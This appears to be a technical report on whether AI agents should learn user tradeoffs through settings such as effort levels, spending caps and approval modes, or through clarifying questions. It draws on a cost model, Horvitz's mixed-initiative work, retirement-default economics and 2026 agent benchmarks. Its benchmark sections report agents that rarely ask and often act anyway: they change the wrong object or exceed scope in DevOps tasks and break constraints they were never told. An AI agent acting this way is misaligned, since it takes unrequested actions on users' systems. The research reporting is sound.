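# Explicit user controls for effort, budget and autonomy as an alternative to clarifying questions

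## Three ways an agent can learn a user's tradeoff

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. The user usually describes the result they want but says little about how long the agent may take, how much money it may spend, or what it may do without checking first. The right limits depend on the user's tradeoff preference, meaning how much of one good (time, money, safety, quality) the user would give up for another on that task. An agent can ask a clarifying question, infer the preference without asking, or follow a setting, which is a control that the user changes directly and that stays in force until the user changes it again.

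Suppose a developer tells a coding agent: "The checkout tests fail about one run in five. Fix them." This task is underspecified because the request omits information the agent needs to do the job as she wants. The agent could make the test suite retry any failing test, which takes five minutes and a few cents. It could also look for the cause, perhaps two processes that write to the same payment record in an unpredictable order. That might take an hour and several dollars of model use, and might require editing code that other teams share.

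If the agent asks the user whether she wants a quick workaround or a fix for the underlying cause, it stops work until she replies. That takes seconds if she is at her desk, but it could take forty minutes if she is in a meeting. If the agent infers her preference instead, it might see in the project notes that the release is tomorrow, conclude that speed matters, and add retries as a workaround. That guess is reasonable but wrong if she wanted the fault fixed before the release.

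Settings let the developer state her tradeoff in advance. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one command can set effort, budget and autonomy. According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, a user can start an unattended run at high effort, with a five-dollar cap, in a mode that approves file edits but not most other commands. The agent then looks for the cause until it finds it or reaches the cap. But she chose those settings for her work in general, so if she wants the workaround this time, the agent will take the wrong approach. A developer who has never changed the settings gets the defaults, which are based on someone else's guess about what she wants.

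### The kinds of setting

An effort level is a named setting for how much work a model should put into a request. Anthropic's *Effort* page lists five, from low to max. Most Claude models default to high, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. The page calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers bill by the token). At low effort, a model still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would at a higher level.

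A thinking budget is a numerical limit on the tokens a model may use for reasoning before it answers. Anthropic is phasing out this control, and several of its recent models return an error if a developer sets a budget. The company tells developers to combine an effort level with adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model determines how long to reason for each request. The model therefore infers part of what developers used to set.

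A spending cap limits how much money or how many credits or tokens an agent can use before it must stop or ask the user. Claude Code's cap for unattended runs uses an estimate of the bill, and spending can exceed the cap. Docker's agent software lets users cap cost, tokens and working time in any combination, but applies no cap by default. When subscribers on individual plans reach their spend limit, Claude Code prompts them to raise or remove it.

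An approval mode sets which actions an agent may take without the user's consent. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes modes ranging from Manual, in which the agent may only read without asking, to one that skips nearly every check. The user has to operate the control to switch modes and cannot do it by typing a request into the chat, which distinguishes a setting from an instruction in conversation.

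These controls do not substitute for one another. An effort level influences how much work the agent does but doesn't limit it. A cap stops the work at a limit without changing how the agent goes about it, so a user who combines high effort with a low cap may pay for half of a thorough investigation. An approval mode neither influences nor limits the amount of work, and an agent with full permission to act can still build the wrong thing.

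### Clarifying questions and permission prompts

Products often show permission prompts and clarifying questions in the same window. An agent uses a permission prompt to ask for the user's consent to one particular action, such as deleting a file, and a clarifying question to ask what the user wants. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build on Claude's agent software, describes a single mechanism that handles both and pauses the work until the user responds. A permission prompt returns "allow" or "deny", possibly with changes to the action, while a clarifying question returns the user's selection from multiple-choice options.

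A developer who approves forty permission prompts still has not told the agent whether she wanted the workaround or a fix for the underlying cause. A looser approval mode does not stop clarifying questions either, because no mode in Claude Code answers them for the user. The number of users who turn off permission prompts therefore measures how willing users are to keep approving actions, and should not be taken as a measure of how they feel about questions in general.

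Users can create a setting from a permission prompt. When they approve an action, they can have the software save the answer as an allow rule, a standing instruction to skip the prompt for matching actions. This lets them create the setting when it becomes relevant, with one extra choice in a window that is already open.

### What each route costs

A small model makes the comparison explicit by measuring everything in minutes of the user's time. The model is this report's own illustration, and its values don't come from any study.

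| Term | Meaning | Value | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance that an inference, or an untouched default, is wrong for the user | 0.3 | Tests of agents on underspecified tasks when they cannot ask |
| L | Loss from a wrong choice | 10 min | Records of rework, overspending and unwanted actions |
| q | Interruption from one question | 2 min | Counts of questions and the time users take to answer |
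| e | Chance that the choice is still wrong after an answer | 0.05 | Tests that compare results with and without answers |
| s | Effort of finding and changing the setting | 5 min | Studies of how users find and operate the control |
| n | Number of tasks over which the chosen value stays in force | 50 | Logs of how long users keep a value |
| r | Chance that the chosen value is wrong for a given task | 0.1 | Comparisons of one effort level or approval mode across tasks |
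| f | Share of users who change the setting | unknown | Usage logs |

If the agent infers the tradeoff, the user loses pL per task, which is 3.0 minutes here. If the agent asks, the user loses q + eL, or 2.5 minutes. A user who changes the setting loses s/n + rL, or 1.1 minutes: 0.1 for the effort of changing it, spread over fifty tasks, and 1 for the tasks that the chosen value doesn't fit. A user who leaves the setting alone loses pL, or 3.0 minutes, the same as with inference.

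The setting takes by far the least time for people who use it, but is no better than a guess for everyone else. If a fraction f of users use it, the average time over all users is f × 1.1 + (1 − f) × 3.0, or 3.0 − 1.9f minutes. That is less than the 2.5 minutes for asking only when f exceeds 0.5/1.9, about 26%.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a wrong choice wastes 20 minutes instead of 10, the expected loss rises to 6.0 minutes for inferring, 3.0 for asking and 2.1 for a changed setting, and the setting beats asking only if at least about 77% of users change it. Above 38 minutes, asking wins even if every user has changed the setting, because an answer about the current task is wrong less often (e) than a value chosen for tasks in general (r). When a mistake wastes less than 8 minutes, asking loses more time than inferring, so the agent should not ask. The number of tasks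 also matters, because a changed setting makes up for the five minutes it takes, relative to inferring, only from the third task onwards.

Two of the model's simplifications are questionable. The first is that an untouched default is wrong exactly as often as an inference. A default is one guess for all users and tasks, so an agent that has read the project notes could be more or less accurate. The second is that the agent asks on every task. If it asked only on the 30% of tasks where its guess would have been wrong, asking would take 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 minutes per task on average, less than the changed setting takes. No agent knows exactly when its guesses will be wrong, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on asking at the right times.

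### When to act and when to ask

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), the standard treatment of that problem, is older than language models. Horvitz developed the approach at Microsoft Research for LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email software. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, using a text classifier that Horvitz had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

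The argument starts from four outcomes. The user either wants the action or does not, and the program either acts or does not. Each outcome gets a utility u between zero and one. Write g for the probability that the user wants the action. The expected utilities are:

- acting: g × u(act, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(act, unwanted)
- not acting: g × u(no act, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(no act, unwanted)

These are two straight lines when plotted against g, and they cross at a threshold. The program should act when g is above the threshold and leave the user alone when g is below it. Asking adds a third line. It starts above the line for acting, because a needless question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, and ends below it, because asking before a wanted action is usually worse than simply acting. If asking is ever the best choice, it is best in a middle range of g, and two thresholds replace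 the single one: the first between leaving the user alone and asking, and the second between asking and acting.

Suppose a right choice is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and a question 0.8 whether or not the user wanted the action. The program should do nothing when g is below 0.2, act when it is above 0.8, and ask in between. If the user is busy and a question is worth only 0.6, the band for asking shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6. If a question is worth 0.5, the band disappears and the program should never ask. One of Horvitz's design principles is that a system should use dialogue to resolve important uncertainties, but weigh this against the risk of bothering the user needlessly.

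The upper threshold comes from the cost model above, in which asking is better than inferring when p exceeds (q + eL)/L. With the values in the table, this is 0.25, so the agent should act on its own judgement when it is more than 75% sure.

Horvitz also held that these utilities change with circumstances. An unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, so the threshold for acting rises. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so the threshold falls. In timing data from several users, he found that people spent more time on longer messages before accepting help, though the delay levelled off for very long ones. The interruption cost q therefore varies too. Two minutes may be about right for a question asked just after the developer finishes something, but far too low for one that interrupts other work. A value she chose last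 month doesn't adjust to these changes, which is one source of the error r.

LookOut combined inference with user settings. Users could put it in a manual mode, in which it acted only on a click. They could also replace the built-in utilities with their own, or enter the two thresholds directly. This was an early user setting for when a program would ask. The three routes can therefore work together, with a setting that fixes how sure the agent must be before it acts without asking. Horvitz gives no figures on how many people adjusted the thresholds, and few office workers seem likely to enter a probability. His rule also needs a reliable g. An agent that is confidently wrong about what its user wants will pass the upper threshold and act without asking.

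### When a forced choice beats a default

In the cost model, the weak point of a setting is f, the share of users who ever change it. A product could instead require users to choose before they start. Economists have studied this option in retirement saving, where defaults also tend to persist. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examined a large American financial firm that had used both a required choice and a default for its 401(k) plan (a workplace pension to which employees contribute from their pay), though it hadn't intended an experiment. Until November 1997, new employees had to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join. After that, they stayed out of the plan unless they phoned to enrol.

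Three months after joining the firm, 69% of the employees who had to decide by a deadline whether to enroll were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who could put off the decision. The second group took thirty months to reach the same level. The deadline does not seem to have made people choose carelessly. Adjusted for pay, age, sex and marital status, their contribution rates were similar to those of the other group thirty months into the job.

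The comparison is flawed because the firm replaced paper with the telephone and added loans and investment funds at the same time. Carroll and colleagues think these changes made the plan more attractive and that their estimate is therefore, if anything, too low. However, they could not separate the effect of the forced choice from that of dropping the paper form.

A higher enrolment rate does not prove that people are better off, so Carroll and colleagues built a model to assess whether they are. A worker starts at a default savings rate d and has a best rate x. The effort of switching varies randomly from period to period. In each period, the worker either switches to x for good or waits and suffers a loss of κ(x − d)², where κ is a constant that scales the loss. The total expected loss is the average effort of the eventual switch plus the per-period loss multiplied by the expected number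 of periods spent waiting. A worker with a 90% chance of waiting in each period suffers the per-period loss nine times on average.

Waiting can be sensible, since next week may be less busy. Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate burdens, makes it a problem. In the model, this bias is a factor β that multiplies everything in the future. β = 1 means no bias, and lower values mean stronger procrastination.

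With moderate present bias, the people who suffer most are those whose best rate lies at a middling distance from the default. Someone far from it loses so much that they switch at once, and someone close to it loses little by staying. In between, the loss is too small to prompt action and large enough to add up. Carroll and colleagues then ask which regime minimises the total loss over a population whose best rates spread evenly over some range:

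- If β is low enough, a forced choice is best however similar people are.
- For intermediate β, a forced choice is best when people's best rates spread widely, and a default in the middle of the range is best when they do not.
- For β closer to 1, the middle default is still best for a homogeneous population. For a varied one, the best policy is a default towards one end of the range, which suits the people near it and pushes those far away to switch quickly.

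The same reasoning qualifies the 26% threshold, which assumes that users who change a setting are no different from those who leave it alone. In the savings data, employees who wanted a contribution rate further from the default of zero enrolled sooner. Suppose 20% of an agent's users change the setting, and the default would have been wrong 70% of the time for them but is wrong only 20% of the time for the rest. The overall error rate is still 30%, but the setting now takes 1.8 minutes on average and is better than asking, even though fewer than 26% of users change it. Usage logs alone can't show whether few users change a setting because the default suits most of them or because it is slightly wrong for many who never get round to fixing it.

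In the cost model, a forced choice brings f to 100%, and everyone loses only the 1.1 minutes associated with a changed setting, provided they choose as well as the volunteers did. A person who runs the agent only once loses 6.0 minutes, twice as much as with a guess. Software also may not match the firm's compliance, because a dialog box on first launch is much easier to dismiss than the firm's form. Only about 5% of employees failed to return that form, which arrived in a packet with legally required paperwork, and the personnel department sent reminders.

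Gentler measures gave mixed results. Carroll and colleagues looked at 1,503 employees of another company who were not in its retirement plan and had received a survey about retirement saving. Over the next four months, 3.3% of those who answered the survey enrolled, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't. Employees chose whether to answer, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that users only need to be told that a setting exists. Making the choice easier, which lowers s in the cost model, worked better. Letting employees join with a preselected package raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points.

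The case for forced choice also depends on people knowing their own best value better than whoever sets the default. Carroll and colleagues consider this plausible for how much to save but implausible for which funds to buy, where they recommend a default. A coding agent's settings involve both kinds of knowledge. The developer knows whether she needs the tests fixed by five o'clock, but the company that built the model has far more data on whether high effort finds an intermittent fault more often than medium. To express her preference as an effort level, she has to answer that technical question, and a forced choice among five levels would require every user to do the same. However, the economic model assumes a benevolent planner, whereas a company that sells tokens, or supplies them under a flat subscription, has a financial stake in the default.

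## What clarifying questions add in tests on underspecified tasks

To judge settings as an alternative to clarifying questions, we need to know how well questions work. In several tests from 2026, researchers removed information from tasks and recorded what agents did. The agents failed far more often without the information, but most were more likely to carry on than to ask for it.

### Gaps in the goal, the context and the constraints

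*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks. The tasks include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task has seven versions, one of which includes everything the agent needs to know. Each of the other six has a gap in the goal (the result the user wants), the context (which files or sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do or open). For each kind of gap, one version is ambiguous and another omits the information.

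In one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the ambiguous-goal version, the request is for "a suitable summary" of the file. In the missing-goal version, the request names the file but doesn't say what to do with it. The instructions for a meeting-scheduling task normally forbid the agent from opening certain profiles and validation packets, which contain protected data. The missing-constraint version leaves out this ban.

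The agents ran on five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), which are the software that gives a model its tools and manages the text it works from. Three attempts at every combination made 20,160 runs. Huang and colleagues scored each run on completion (whether the agent produced the required result by the required steps) and compliance (whether it kept to all the constraints in the full version, including any that its own instructions left out). A run succeeded only if it was complete and compliant.

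| Gap in the request | Observed success | Runs in which the agent asked | Estimated success with answers | Gain per run that asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.5% | – | – | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 50 points |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% | 76 points |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% | 56 points |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% | 62 points |
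| Constraint, ambiguous | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% | 54 points |
| Constraint, missing | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 65 points |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the score of each run that contained a question with the average score of three fully specified runs by the same model and harness on the same task. Runs without a question kept their own score. The overall gain is therefore the share of runs with a question multiplied by the average improvement in those runs. For missing goals, this is 0.318 × 76, or about 24 percentage points.

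Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, the estimated gain is about 15 points in both completion and success for goals, but only 1.2 points in completion and 4.5 in compliance for constraints. The last column of the table suggests that answers about constraints do help, since a run that asked about a constraint gained about as much as a run that asked about the context. The total gain for constraints is small because so few runs asked about them. When constraints were missing, questions reached about 4% of the failures that full information could have repaired, compared with 37% when goals were missing.

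An agent can't finish a task without knowing the goal, so it has a reason to ask about it, but it can finish without knowing a constraint. When constraints were missing, agents completed 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full instructions, but in every completed run they broke a rule they had never seen.

The zero in the table makes the agents look somewhat worse than they should. In the scheduling task, the missing-constraint request also tells the agent to use any validation material that appears useful. An agent that opens the validation packet is following its instructions, and few people would expect it to ask first. The ambiguous version is a better guide because it keeps a general ban on secret material but describes the restricted tools as though the task needed them. Agents complied in 47% of those runs and asked in 6%.

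The estimates tend to overstate the value of the questions agents asked, because they assume that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent uses the answer as well as it would have used complete instructions from the start. They also don't count any rule the agent broke before asking. But they leave out questions that a better agent would have asked, so they aren't an upper limit on what questions could achieve.

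How often an agent asks clarifying questions depends on the harness as well as the model. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs, while the averages for the other three harnesses ranged from 8.5% to 10.7%. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw, but GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). A product team therefore can't assume that a model that asks good questions elsewhere will also do so in the team's own software.

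Vague requests also make runs more expensive. With an ambiguous context, the average run used about 181,000 tokens, 69% more than with full instructions, and succeeded much less often. Huang and colleagues think the agents may have used the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources. A spending cap could cut that search short, but it would not identify the source the user meant.

### Acting, asking and stopping in DevOps work

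Carrying on is more dangerous when the agent cannot undo its actions. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. They used documented incidents, security flaws and tool behaviour to build 69 families of tasks, such as deleting stale branches (old lines of development in a code repository) or rolling back a release. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, all with the same environment and correct action. The versions vary in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained area or a shared production system.

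All the agents ran in fully autonomous mode. A program compared the system before and after each run and counted an overstep if the agent had changed the wrong object or gone beyond the necessary scope. When an agent took no action, a language model classified its final message as a question, a refusal or neither, such as a plan or a dry run.

| Harness and model | Correct action only | Overstepped | Asked | Refused | Stopped without asking |
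| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

(Rows do not add up to 100%, as Ji and colleagues counted empty final messages separately.)

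The agents acted in 48% to 83% of runs, and they overstepped in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. Imprecise targets hurt performance the most. When the instruction named a unique target, 68% of the agents' actions were correct and in scope. This fell to 9% with the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several objects fit. The agents became only slightly more cautious, acting in 60% of runs instead of 71%. They also acted about as often on shared production systems as on contained ones (64.0% against 65.5%).

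Some of these models are small and have newer successors, so the exact rates will date quickly, but the pattern of asking may last longer. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the intended action became vaguer, and the possible scale of the damage made little difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can see the candidates. A dangerous action with a plausible target leaves no obvious missing detail to ask about. If that is right, agents will tend to ask about facts they can list, and less often about how much risk the user would accept.

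The table also shows that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a dry run. Ji and colleagues conjecture that a built-in tool for asking the user explains the difference. They did not test this by adding or removing such a tool while keeping everything else fixed, and the two harnesses differ in many other ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses it ran in.

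Even if the conjecture is right, the additional questions in Codex did not come with fewer mistakes. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in about 33% of runs there and 32% in OpenCode. It stopped silently less often in Codex, which is an improvement, but it also took fewer correct actions (15.5%, compared with 25.3% in OpenCode). Nobody answered the questions, so some of those tasks might have ended well after a reply. But a harness that makes asking easier will not necessarily produce questions in the runs that would otherwise go wrong.

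### Assumptions in deep research

A research agent can also state its assumption and continue. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the user doesn't spend time answering a question and can see what the agent assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies how well this works for deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations.

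Wen and colleagues first studied real conversations in which three junior researchers used one such agent, DR Tulu, for two weeks and rephrased their questions until they were satisfied. In 176 cases, the final question contained information that the initial one had lacked. The initial question lacked the scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three benchmarks and gave the resulting questions to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools.

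The agents seldom asked clarifying questions. When all three kinds of information were removed, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark, and the other two agents asked in at most 2%. In most of the remaining runs, the agent answered as if nothing was missing, which happened in 48% to 93% of runs across the agents and benchmarks. In the rest, the agent stated an assumption and went ahead.

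In three of the four conditions, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no sign of noticing a gap. This doesn't prove that assumptions do harm, because agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large. Wen and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The result does suggest that an agent that recognises serious uncertainty should often ask instead of choosing an interpretation.

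Reports written from underspecified questions can still look sound. One question was about nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. With the operation removed from the question, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score for meeting the original need fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the benchmarks, citations supported the agents' claims about as well as they did with the full questions, so a user who checks the references would find little wrong with a report that answers a different question.

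Removing preferences from the questions lowered scores significantly in four of nine comparisons, while removing scope or terminology did so in seven of nine each. However, far fewer questions had a preference to remove, so small effects were harder to detect. The scoring also measured mainly whether a report covered the right content, so a user who wanted a one-page answer in five minutes could be very dissatisfied with a report that scored well.

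### Questions that users can answer

The cost model assumes that an answer almost always puts the agent right, which depends on whether the user has the missing information. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined this in *Asking What Matters* by removing information such as error messages, software versions or the expected behaviour from issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from software projects. Before starting work, an agent could question a simulated user, a language model that had the complete report.

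A question counted as answerable if the shortened report lacked the answer but the complete one contained it. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could copy, observe or run. "Which Python version?" is answerable, unlike "What is the optimal version?" A user can share an error trace, but is unlikely to know the order in which a program's internal components run. The differences between answerable and unanswerable questions were statistically significant but small.

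By this standard, even good models wrote many poor questions. Only about 37% of GPT-5's were answerable. Asking more questions didn't reliably help. As the number rose, success levelled off and the share that were answerable fell.

The researchers also trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask about the information that had mattered most to success in their earlier runs and that a user could supply. In a test on 250 issues, the same coding agent solved:

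- 22.4% with no questions
- 29.6% with questions from GPT-5 nano, which asked 5.2 per issue on average
- 35.6% with questions from GPT-5, which asked 5.1
- 36.8% with questions from CLARITI, which asked 3.0
- 41.6% with the complete report.

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by three issues, so they are best treated as equally good. More importantly, CLARITI asked about 40% fewer questions to get the same result, so it interrupted the user less.

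These figures give rough values for the cost model. Of the issues that the agent could solve with full information, it failed to solve about 46% when it guessed and 12% after CLARITI's questions, if the sets of solved issues overlap. Both rates are higher than the 30% and 5% in the model's example, but the gap of 34 percentage points still makes a question worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than a few minutes. A real user might do worse than the simulated one by answering hastily or misremembering a version, or better by knowing things that the issue report left out.

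It is less clear how much of CLARITI's success comes from answerability. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left answerability out of the training, the agent solved only 24.4% of issues. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm performance by filling the agent's context with useless text. But about 34% of that version's questions were answerable, the same share as for GPT-5 nano, whose questions led to 29.6% of issues being solved, so something else must account for part of the drop.

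All of these questions concern facts about a bug. Questions about tradeoffs may likewise work best when the agent asks for something the user knows, such as the deadline or the price limit, and works out the rest itself.

### Asking when it makes a difference

How often an agent asks questions is a poor measure of how well it asks, because it can raise that rate by asking every time. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than AM-Bench, measures what a question adds to the result. In its example, an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking for the latest acceptable arrival time could settle the choice, while asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose.

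In their notation, h is the conversation so far and z is a piece of information the agent could request. Q(h, z) is the expected value of the outcome if the agent asks about z and then continues, and V(h) is the expected value if it simply continues. The value of the question is the difference:

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

If a suitable flight is worth 1, and the agent would pick one 50% of the time without asking and 95% of the time after learning the deadline, the question about the deadline is worth 0.45. The question about the airline is worth nothing. A question can have negative value if the agent misuses the answer. A question's value falls as the agent gets better at guessing and rises as it gets better at using answers.

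CLEAT's method is close to Horvitz's comparison of expected utilities, but it learns the difference from experience. During training, the system runs the task several times with the question and several times without, keeping the conversation and hidden user goal the same, and compares the average results. A small controller learns to predict the difference. In use, the agent selects the question with the highest predicted value from a fixed list and asks it if that value is above zero.

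The IN3 benchmark gives an agent credit for asking when an instruction is incomplete and for proceeding when it is complete. The untrained model, Qwen3-4B, was right 65.7% of the time, the best competing method 77.5%, and CLEAT 84.0%. On a set of travel-planning tasks, CLEAT raised the score from 26.7% to 63.7%, while the best alternative reached 50.5%.

Rewarding questions for how much they reveal was less dependable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues used an estimate of information gain to choose which questions to try in training, and scores were lower in two of six settings than without this guidance. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task itself.

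CLEAT's simulated users don't get tired of questions, and the calculation includes a penalty for interrupting them only where a benchmark specifies one. With real users, a predicted gain slightly above zero would rarely justify interrupting their work. A product would need a higher threshold for asking, which it could let users adjust, much as LookOut did.

### Missing facts and tradeoff preferences

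CLEAT's introductory examples of what a travel assistant may need to know include whether the user cares more about price or a flexible ticket, and which reservation they want to change. The first is a tradeoff preference that may well hold for the next trip, so the user could state it once in a setting. The second is a fact about the present request, so an answer from an earlier request would not help.

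The same applies to coding agents. A developer can use an effort level to indicate how long she is usually willing to wait for a thorough job, and a cap to limit what she spends. Neither setting specifies which branch to delete. If she raises the effort level, the agent may examine the repository more carefully and find evidence that one branch is obsolete. But if two branches fit her description equally well, she has to say which she meant. In the cost model, this kind of fact is useful for only one task, so the effort of changing a setting can't be spread over later ones.

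Standing rules can supply some constraints, such as "never open files that contain credentials" or "ask before you touch production". A permission rule could also stop an agent from deleting a protected branch, but the agent would still have to choose among the unprotected ones. The weak result for constraints in AM-Bench matters for settings because agents asked least about constraints, which a standing rule could often supply, and most about goals, which it can't.

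The five studies mainly tested missing facts, goals and rules. Preferences appear in CLEAT's travel tasks and in the deep research study, where they include the desired depth of an answer. No study systematically varied how much time or money a user would give up for quality. The evidence on answers is also limited, because questions went unanswered in AM-Bench, the DevOps tests and the deep research tests, and simulated users replied in the other two. Researchers deliberately made the tasks incomplete, so the failure rates do not measure how often an agent guesses wrongly in ordinary use.

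None of the five compares a user setting with a clarifying question on the same tasks. AM-Bench came close to having what such a comparison needs, but its Codex agents ran with approvals and the sandbox switched off, so the results can't show how many violations a stricter approval mode would have prevented or how many legitimate steps it would have delayed. A direct comparison could run the constraint tasks once with that mode on and once with a person answering the agent's questions. To cover tradeoffs between time, money and quality, it would also need tasks on which users' preferences differ, so that a quick workaround counts as success for one person and failure for another.

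## What a reasoning-effort setting changes

An effort level can replace a question about speed and thoroughness only if it does what the user expects. Providers describe the levels by speed, cost and quality, but their effect on the result depends on the model and the task.

### From the menu to the model

In the Claude app, a user clicks the model's name, then "Effort", and picks from a menu that marks one level as "Default". Anthropic warns that higher levels take longer and use up a subscriber's allowance faster. Developers who call the model from their own software can set the level in a field of each request. Leaving the field out has the same effect as choosing the default.

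The system then writes the level into the prompt, the text the model processes before it responds. The level works only because the model was trained to behave differently when the prompt contains "low" than when it contains "high".

Because the level is part of the prompt, changing it during a conversation can be expensive. Providers keep a processed copy of the earlier text to avoid reprocessing it for each request, and a new level can make that copy useless. With recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, developers can avoid this problem by adding the new level later in the conversation, which leaves the earlier text unchanged.

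The effort level affects the model's reasoning, its tool calls and its written text. According to Anthropic, a model at low effort tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one, and start work without an introduction. At higher effort, it may explain its plan first, make more tool calls and comment its code more fully. For the developer with the intermittent test failure, the agent might run the tests twice and edit one file at low effort, but run them thirty times and read the payment code before changing anything at high effort.

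The effect of an effort setting differs between models. Changing the effort level on Claude Opus 5 doesn't reliably shorten its replies, so Anthropic tells developers to ask for short ones in the prompt. At lower levels, Claude Opus 4.7 keeps to what the user asked for instead of doing extra work. In long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or check, or to stop early, when effort is low. A user who chooses low effort to save time may not realise that the model could check less.

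### From token budgets to levels

Thinking budgets are set as numbers instead of named levels. Older Claude models require a budget whenever a developer turns on reasoning, according to AWS's *Extended thinking* (2026), a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service. Google's Gemini 2.5 also takes a number. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* lists its maximum as 24,576 or 32,768 tokens, and lists 0 as the setting that turns reasoning off and −1 as the one that lets the model decide.

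Anthropic and Google have since moved to named levels. Gemini 3 takes a level from minimal to high, and Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes the levels as "relative allowances for thinking rather than strict token guarantees". Even the minimal level doesn't guarantee that the model won't reason. Claude Opus 4.7 was the first of Anthropic's Opus models to reject budgets, as AWS's *Adaptive thinking* explains. OpenAI already used named levels with o3, which had only low, medium and high, and has since added levels below low and above high.

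A fixed budget works poorly when tasks vary in difficulty. A limit of 16,000 tokens is far more than is needed to rename a variable, but may be too little to diagnose a fault that appears once in five runs. Anthropic claims that adaptive thinking, which lets the model determine how much to reason, can outperform a fixed budget on many workloads, especially long agent tasks and those that mix easy and hard requests. It gives no supporting figures, and concedes that budgets suit developers who need predictable delays or precise control of reasoning costs.

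OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the company's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder about complex ones at every effort level, so two requests at high effort can differ greatly in time and price.

Developers who need a firm limit can still cap the total output. But if an OpenAI model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the developer pays for the reasoning and receives no visible answer. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when first trying these models.

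The same level can also mean different things from one model to the next. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did no reasoning by default, whereas GPT-5.5 defaults to medium. Anthropic also recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so "high" doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5, and it advises developers to test the levels again with each new model. (It changed the default in Claude Code, too, in early 2026.)

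These changes shorten the useful life of a user's choice. If a new model arrives after ten tasks instead of the fifty assumed in the cost model, a changed setting takes 1.5 minutes per task instead of 1.1, which is still less than asking a clarifying question takes. A user who keeps the old level without noticing that its meaning has changed may lose more, because the level will be wrong for more tasks.

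### Whether a level changes how often an agent asks

To make an agent more autonomous and reduce clarifying questions, OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written for a 2025 model, recommends raising the effort level and instructing the agent to choose a reasonable assumption, proceed, and document the assumption for the user. Because the guide combines the two changes, it doesn't show what raising the effort level would do alone, and the instruction could account for most of the effect.

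The advice for newer models is to change the prompt. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than its predecessors to ask when an answer could change the result, and it sometimes stops when the user expects it to continue. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives developers several prompts that make it act more independently, and doesn't suggest changing the effort level for this purpose.

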